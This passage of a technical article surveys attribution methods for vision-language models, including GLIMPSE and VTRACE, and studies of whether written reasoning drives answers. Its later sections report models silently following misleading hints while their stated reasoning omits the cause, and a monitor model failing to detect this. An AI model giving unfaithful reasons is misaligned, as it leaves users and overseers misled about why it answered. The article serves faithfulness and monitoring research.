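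Interventions are most informative when they test effects several steps away. With attention fixed, suppressing the racket feature in the earlier chain must lower the input to the second feature by 3, because that is how the edge was calculated. A real test is whether the logit for "yes" then falls by the predicted amount in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues, also keeping attention fixed, switched off every feature in the graphs for 20 text prompts. The graphs' predicted influence on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also found that the internal states of the substitute and original models responded similarly one layer after a change, but diverged more and more over the following layers.

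*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) reports a better-controlled test on models that generate images from text. Annotators compared each original image with one generated after an intervention, without knowing which intervention had produced it. One aim was to overcome the model's tendency to give objects their usual colour. With the same number of features changed, changing those chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time.

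Researchers could test the six-finger case in a similar way. They could collect many photographs of unusual hands, then choose influential features from the graphs and an equal number that are just as active but have little influence. They would then suppress each set in the original Gemma, with attention free to change, and measure how far the probability of "5" falls. Repeating the procedure with a second set of transcoders would show whether the hand-and-five features belong to Gemma or only to one particular set of transcoders.

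## Following influence through a generated answer

An attribution graph covers one word of output, but many VLMs write a paragraph or more of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model responds to the tennis photograph with "The player is holding a racket, so the answer is yes." When it reaches "yes", the word "racket" is already in its input and may be enough to produce the answer. A map for "yes" could then give the racket's patches near-zero scores. Those scores might be right for the last step, but they would leave out the patches' influence on the word "racket".

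Covering the racket can also give different results depending on whether the earlier words stay fixed. If they do, the model may still answer "yes" because "racket" is already in its text. If the model generates the whole response again, it may describe the player's hand as empty and answer "no". Only the second experiment measures the patch's total effect, because it lets the patch change which words the model generates. Researchers still usually keep the words fixed so they can compare the probability of the same response before and after masking.

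### Subtracting the maps of earlier words

Earlier words can also make a map highlight too much. In one caption that Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, examined, the model mentioned a plate and then a fork, and an ordinary map for "fork" lit up the plate as well. Their method, Token Activation Map, tries to remove this interference:

1. For each word, take the model's output vector at every image token and multiply it by the weights that the model uses to compute that word's logit. Keep the positive results as the word's map, A.
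2. Average the maps of all earlier words, including those in the prompt, and give more weight to words related to the one being explained. Call the result E.
3. Find the number s that makes sE as close as possible to A, and subtract sE from A.
4. Smooth away isolated bright spots and replace negative values with zero.

For example, suppose A gives 2 to the plate's patch and 3 to the fork's, while E gives them 4 and 0. The best fit is s = 0.5, and the subtraction leaves 0 and 3. The plate's score would fall to 0 however high it was originally. If the model wrote "fork" partly because forks often lie beside plates, covering the plate would make "fork" less likely, but the cleaned map would not show this.

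Li and colleagues compared the maps for object names with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, and checked that maps for function words like "the" stayed mostly dark. On COCO captions from a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, the overlap for object names rose from 21.2 percent with Grad-CAM to 27.4 percent, and the dark share for function words rose from 51.9 to 68.4 percent. The subtraction mainly darkened the maps for function words. On its own, it improved object overlap by only 1.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the smoothing alone.

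They acknowledge that these scores measure plausibility. They think masking tests don't suit generative models, because masking the image changes the text the model generates. Keeping the response fixed avoids that problem. Other researchers have tested Token Activation Map this way, and its results ranged from clearly better than a random order to slightly worse, depending on the model.

There is also reason to doubt maps built from the last layer's output at image tokens, because the model doesn't use that output. Later words get image information through attention inside the layers. Similarity maps for CLIP have the same weakness. Li and colleagues call their subtraction "estimated causal inference", but it involves no intervention on the model, so it isn't a causal explanation in the usual sense.

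### One map for a whole response

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, instead combines the maps of all the generated words into one. GLIMPSE computes a version of gradient-weighted attention for each word, with extra weight for deeper layers and for layers with large gradients. It then takes a weighted average:

response map = Σₜ βₜ × mapₜ, with βₜ proportional to pₜ × aₜ

Here pₜ is the probability the model gave word t, and aₜ is the average relevance of the question's words to word t. Words that have high probability and are closely related to the question therefore count most. This takes one backward pass per generated word.

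The weights are a sensible way to summarise a response, but they don't measure how much a word affected the answer. In one example, a model listed the food on a table and included noodles that weren't there. GLIMPSE gave "noodles" little weight because the model was unsure of it. The low weight helps show what supported the response overall, but anyone investigating the mistake needs the map for "noodles".

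Shen tested GLIMPSE on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with the human maps that Das and colleagues had collected. The rank correlation with the human maps was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for the best alternative. The table shows deletion and insertion areas over the first 30 percent of patches:

| Order of patches | Deletion area | Insertion area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention rollout | 0.901 | 0.133 |
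| Grad-CAM | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, last 12 layers | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | 0.589 | 0.502 |

GLIMPSE did much better than the other methods, but the human maps beat it on both tests without using any information about the model. The model must have relied to a fair extent on the regions that people found relevant, and GLIMPSE missed some of that reliance.

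Without the weighting of deeper layers, the correlation with human maps fell from 0.25 to −0.17. Shen reports the settings that worked best and compared them only by agreement with human maps, so the design leans towards plausibility. An earlier study using a version of IGOS++ found a correlation of −0.20 with similar human maps. Shen argues that the earlier method gave a misleading picture and that the models are not really misaligned with people. However, the two studies used different models, and agreement with people doesn't show which method is more faithful. GLIMPSE's maps sometimes differ from human maps for what may be good reasons. When the model correctly identified a clay tennis court, the map highlighted the surface and the lines, while people had focused on the player.

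### Adding up every route

GLIMPSE's response map is still static, but VTRACE, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in September 2026, follows influence from word to word. It starts by scoring how much each token contributes directly to each later one. In every layer, attention adds an update to the later token's vector, and VTRACE measures how well the earlier token's contribution lines up with that update:

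Wᵢⱼ = average over layers of max(0, Σ aⱼᵢ (fᵢ · Δⱼ)) / ‖Δⱼ‖

The sum runs over attention heads, aⱼᵢ is the attention weight from token j to token i, and Δⱼ is the whole update to token j. The vector fᵢ is the information that the head takes from token i, minus the average for all input tokens of the same kind, image or text. Subtracting the average leaves what is distinctive about a patch or word.

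The table W contains only direct contributions. Multiplying it by itself gives the two-step routes, multiplying again gives the three-step routes, and so on. VTRACE adds them all:

R = gW + g²W² + g³W³ + … = (I − gW)⁻¹ − I

The number g sets the weight given to longer routes, and I is the identity matrix. A token can influence only later tokens, so no route can loop back. The sum therefore has finitely many terms, and the formula is exact.

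Take a patch that contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to a reasoning word, which in turn contributes 0.8 to the answer. With g = 1, the patch's total influence is

0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

A method that counts only direct contributions would report a fifth of this total. With g = 0.5, the total would be 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.15. Yuan and colleagues divide W by its largest entry and then use g = 1. The map that Gong and colleagues used for Saliency-R1 also traced influence through the reasoning, but only along paths with a single intermediate step there.

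In one of their examples, the evidence was an officer's cap, and reasoning words such as "wearing" and "badge" carried information about it. The cap ranked 164th out of 176 patches when they counted only direct contributions, 51st when they followed only the strongest route, and 2nd when they added up all the routes. The rank depends heavily on which routes are counted, but we can't conclude from this that 2nd is correct.

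The totals in R are not shares of anything, and they can become very large. Suppose every token contributes w directly to every later token. With n tokens in between, the total influence of one token on another is

w × (1 + w)ⁿ

For w = 0.1 and n = 50, this is about 11.7, although the direct contribution is only 0.1. Counting longer routes therefore favours tokens far from the answer, even when all the direct contributions are equal. In another of their results, the image received 0.7 percent of the answer's credit from direct contributions, 6.2 percent from routes of up to eight steps, and 8.5 percent from all routes. Some of that increase is probably due to the image's position, which is usually near the start of the sequence.

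The sum also ignores the order of the layers, because W averages over them. Suppose a reasoning word's position takes in information from a patch only in the last layer, while the answer takes in information from that position only in the first layer. No information can travel from the patch to the answer by this route, but the product of the two scores is still positive. Information that arrives in the last layer can still influence which word the model writes next, but W has no entry for that step because it covers only attention.

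VTRACE scores a token by multiplying its total influence on the response by one plus the total influence it has received from earlier tokens. If two patches each have an influence of 0.5 on the response, one that received nothing from earlier tokens scores 0.5, while one that received 1 scores 1. Patches usually enter the model row by row from the top, so this could favour the lower part of an image.

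### Balancing image against text

The last step splits the total credit between the image and the prompt. VTRACE masks the whole image, then the whole prompt, then both, and records how far the log-probability of the original response falls each time. It then uses two-player Shapley values to calculate each share from these three drops.

For example, suppose the drops are 2 for the image, 5 for the text and 9 for both. The image's Shapley value is ½ (2 + 9 − 5) = 3 and the text's is ½ (5 + 9 − 2) = 6, so the image should get a third of the credit. If the image scores add up to 1 and the text scores to 8, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 4, which gives the image 4 out of 12. This does not change the ranking of the patches.

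Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, mostly using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They kept each response fixed and explained all of it, including the reasoning. When they ranked image and text tokens together, VTRACE's average insertion area was about 0.61, compared with 0.57 for the best alternative on each benchmark, or 7.1 percent higher. Its average deletion area was about 0.18, compared with 0.22, or 18.0 percent lower. With image tokens alone, the improvements were 6.8 percent for insertion and 9.3 percent for deletion.

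They also removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Insertion, image only | Deletion, image only | Insertion, joint | Deletion, joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full VTRACE | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| No subtraction of averages | 0.625 | 0.340 | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Direct contributions only | 0.578 | 0.362 | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| No rescaling | 0.631 | 0.327 | 0.602 | 0.200 |

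Rescaling and evaluation both use the drop in the response's likelihood under masking, so VTRACE has a built-in advantage on the joint test. The advantage seems small, because without rescaling the joint areas got worse by only 0.008 and 0.013. The image-only results stayed the same, since rescaling can't change the order of the patches. Most of the improvement came from adding up indirect routes, which also improved IFR, another attribution method that by itself traces only direct contributions to the answer.

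VTRACE also beat the best alternative when the model's answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. With image tokens alone, its insertion area was 0.054 higher for right answers and 0.033 higher for wrong ones. The gains held for three other models, with a few narrow exceptions. Explaining a whole response took a median of 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.24 for a single part of it.

However, these tests keep the response fixed, so masking a patch can lower the probability of the word "racket" but can't make the model write a different word and then reach a different answer. Evaluating the whole response partly makes up for this, because it counts the drop in probability at "racket", which an evaluation of the final answer alone would miss. A direct test would blur the highest-ranked patches, let the model write a new response, and count how often the answer changed.

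Yuan and colleagues also used VTRACE in training, giving the response tokens with the highest scores 1.5 times the weight of the rest. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL trained this way averaged 65.3 on eight benchmarks, compared with 64.0 after the same training with equal weights. It is hard to know whether the scores themselves helped without a control that gives the extra weight to random tokens, and the experiments with HINT showed that results without such a control can mislead.

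In a separate check, they blurred patches one at a time and compared the measured effects with each method's top patches. VTRACE did best in two of the four examples shown, tied in one and came slightly behind in the other. They suggest that it can miss regions that the written reasoning doesn't clearly mention, so its results depend on the quality of that reasoning.

### Does the reasoning affect the answer?

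A model's written reasoning could contribute little to its answer if the model has already settled on one. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, from April 2026, tested this with questions about mathematics, physics and other sciences. The researchers stopped each of 18 models after every reasoning step and measured the probability of each answer option. The models often settled on their final answer before the first step or soon after it, and later steps mostly made that answer more probable.

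The detailed counts are less one-sided. They compare two 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on 436 geometry and other mathematics problems that come with a full text description:

| Answer before and after reasoning | Ordinary version | Version trained to reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right, then right | 242 | 122 |
| Right, then wrong | 30 | 5 |
| Wrong, then right | 96 | 185 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 68 | 124 |

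The version trained to reason was right 29 percent of the time before it wrote anything, barely better than guessing among four options, and 70 percent of the time afterwards. In most of these cases, its reasoning can hardly have been a justification for an early choice. With no limit on the number of steps, it settled on its right answers after a median of six steps, compared with zero for the ordinary version. Both versions settled on their wrong answers after a median of one step, so early commitment was more typical of the reasoning version's wrong answers than of its right ones.

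Reasoning can also lead a model away from a right answer. In one problem, a diagram showed two lines crossing at 50 degrees, and the model had to give the opposite angle, which is also 50 degrees. The 32-billion-parameter version trained to reason favoured the right option at first, but switched to 130 degrees as soon as it began to write. It then justified this by describing the two angles as adjacent. When problems appeared only as an image, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter version changed 47 of its 153 initially right answers to wrong ones.

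Changing the words tests more directly whether they matter. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, put one false statement about the image at the start of the reasoning of ten open-weight models. The models recovered from the false statement only 50 percent of the time on photographs of natural scenes that they had understood unaided. When the statement had no content, they kept 94 percent of their accuracy. When the evidence was text instead of an image, they recovered from a false statement 86 percent of the time. The image was available throughout, but the models often didn't use it to check what was already in their reasoning.

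*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in questions about depth and position. When the researchers corrected the first spatial relation a model had written, five of six models were 14 to 35 percentage points more accurate than when they answered directly. The researchers also swapped in an image that contradicted a correct sentence the model had written. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new image, while Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4 followed their own text. This difference may not be due to the models alone, because the last three ran with reasoning switched off, while at least Claude and GPT could reason again before answering.

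Planted text may not influence an answer in exactly the same way as text the model wrote itself. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) changed one clinical detail in the reasoning of medical VLMs, such as the side of the body or the severity of a finding, and gave the edited reasoning back to the models. Whether the answer followed the edit depended mainly on how and where the researchers inserted the text. An edit can therefore show that words in a certain position can control the answer, but it is a less reliable way to estimate how much they do so in an ordinary response.

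### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

Reasoning that affects an answer can still misrepresent how the model reached it. The April study tested this by adding misleading hints to problems that appeared entirely within an image. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain answer, and another told the model that it had bribed someone for the solution. The researchers used only problems that the model usually solved without a hint, and sampled ten responses with and without each hint. Every type of hint consistently moved the models towards the wrong option, except a line of debugging output that only implied an answer.

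A second model then read the reasoning and tried to detect the influence. In one task it was told about the hint and judged whether the hint had affected the answer, and in the other it was not told and judged whether the reasoning relied on the image. For two ordinary models, detection generally worked better in the second task, because their short reasoning visibly failed to support their answers. For two models trained to reason, telling the second model about the hint helped, because their reasoning often mentioned it, but their long descriptions of the diagram made their answers look as if they came from the image.

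Two examples show how different these failures are. Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55 degrees, noted that this was not an option, and chose the 90 degrees that the hint had suggested. It never mentioned the hint, so its stated reasoning left out the apparent cause of its answer. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking worked out the right length from the diagram, then wrote that the professor had given another answer and chose that one, so its reasoning did include the cause. The second model, which read this reasoning, wrongly judged the answer to be based on the image, although its instructions told it to decide otherwise when a final answer contradicts what the reasoning found in the image.

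Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with chest X-rays in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. They altered the text or the image and scored the explanations of six VLMs on clinical accuracy, whether they credited the right causes, and whether their confidence was suitable. Four radiologists checked the automatic scoring. Its agreement with them was strong for causes (Kendall correlation 0.67), moderate for clinical accuracy (0.39) and close to zero for confidence (0.09). All three figures were within the range of agreement among the radiologists themselves, so they can't have agreed much about confidence either.

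Proprietary models scored 25.0 percent for crediting the causes of their answers, compared with 1.4 percent for open-source models, even though some open-source models answered just as accurately. The gap in clinical accuracy was much smaller, at 36.1 percent compared with 31.7 percent. Text cues changed the explanations more than visual cues did, and a model that acknowledged a cue did not necessarily base its explanation on the image. Even the proprietary models' score for crediting causes was low, so a doctor who read these explanations to learn why a model gave its answer would often be misled.

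### Correct attribution through misleading text

Attribution methods such as VTRACE don't require a model's written reasoning to be true. They treat the words as inputs to later steps, and a false sentence can influence an answer as much as a true one. Suppose a model recognises tennis from the racket but writes, "The lines on the court show that this is tennis, so yes." The sentence misdescribes how the model recognised tennis, and a reader who trusted it would look at the lines. A faithful attribution would still highlight the racket's patches and trace their influence to the word "tennis" and from there to "yes".

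The same applies to the answer of 90 degrees. Its stated reasoning was about angles, but a faithful attribution should lead back to the hint in the prompt. Researchers could collect responses in which adding a hint changed the answer, so that the correct attribution is known, and check whether VTRACE ranks the hint's words above the rest of the input. They could do the same with planted statements like those of Lyu and colleagues. The planted words should get more credit when the model adopts the false claim than when it recovers.

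Such a test would also help with the opposite problem, in which an attribution method overstates the influence of some words. A model whose answer was already fixed as "yes" at the start may still attend to every later sentence while it writes the answer, and VTRACE would count that attention as influence. Cutting the reasoning short can reveal this. If the model gives the same answer after one step as after ten, the other nine were not necessary for that answer, however much influence the sum over routes assigns to them.
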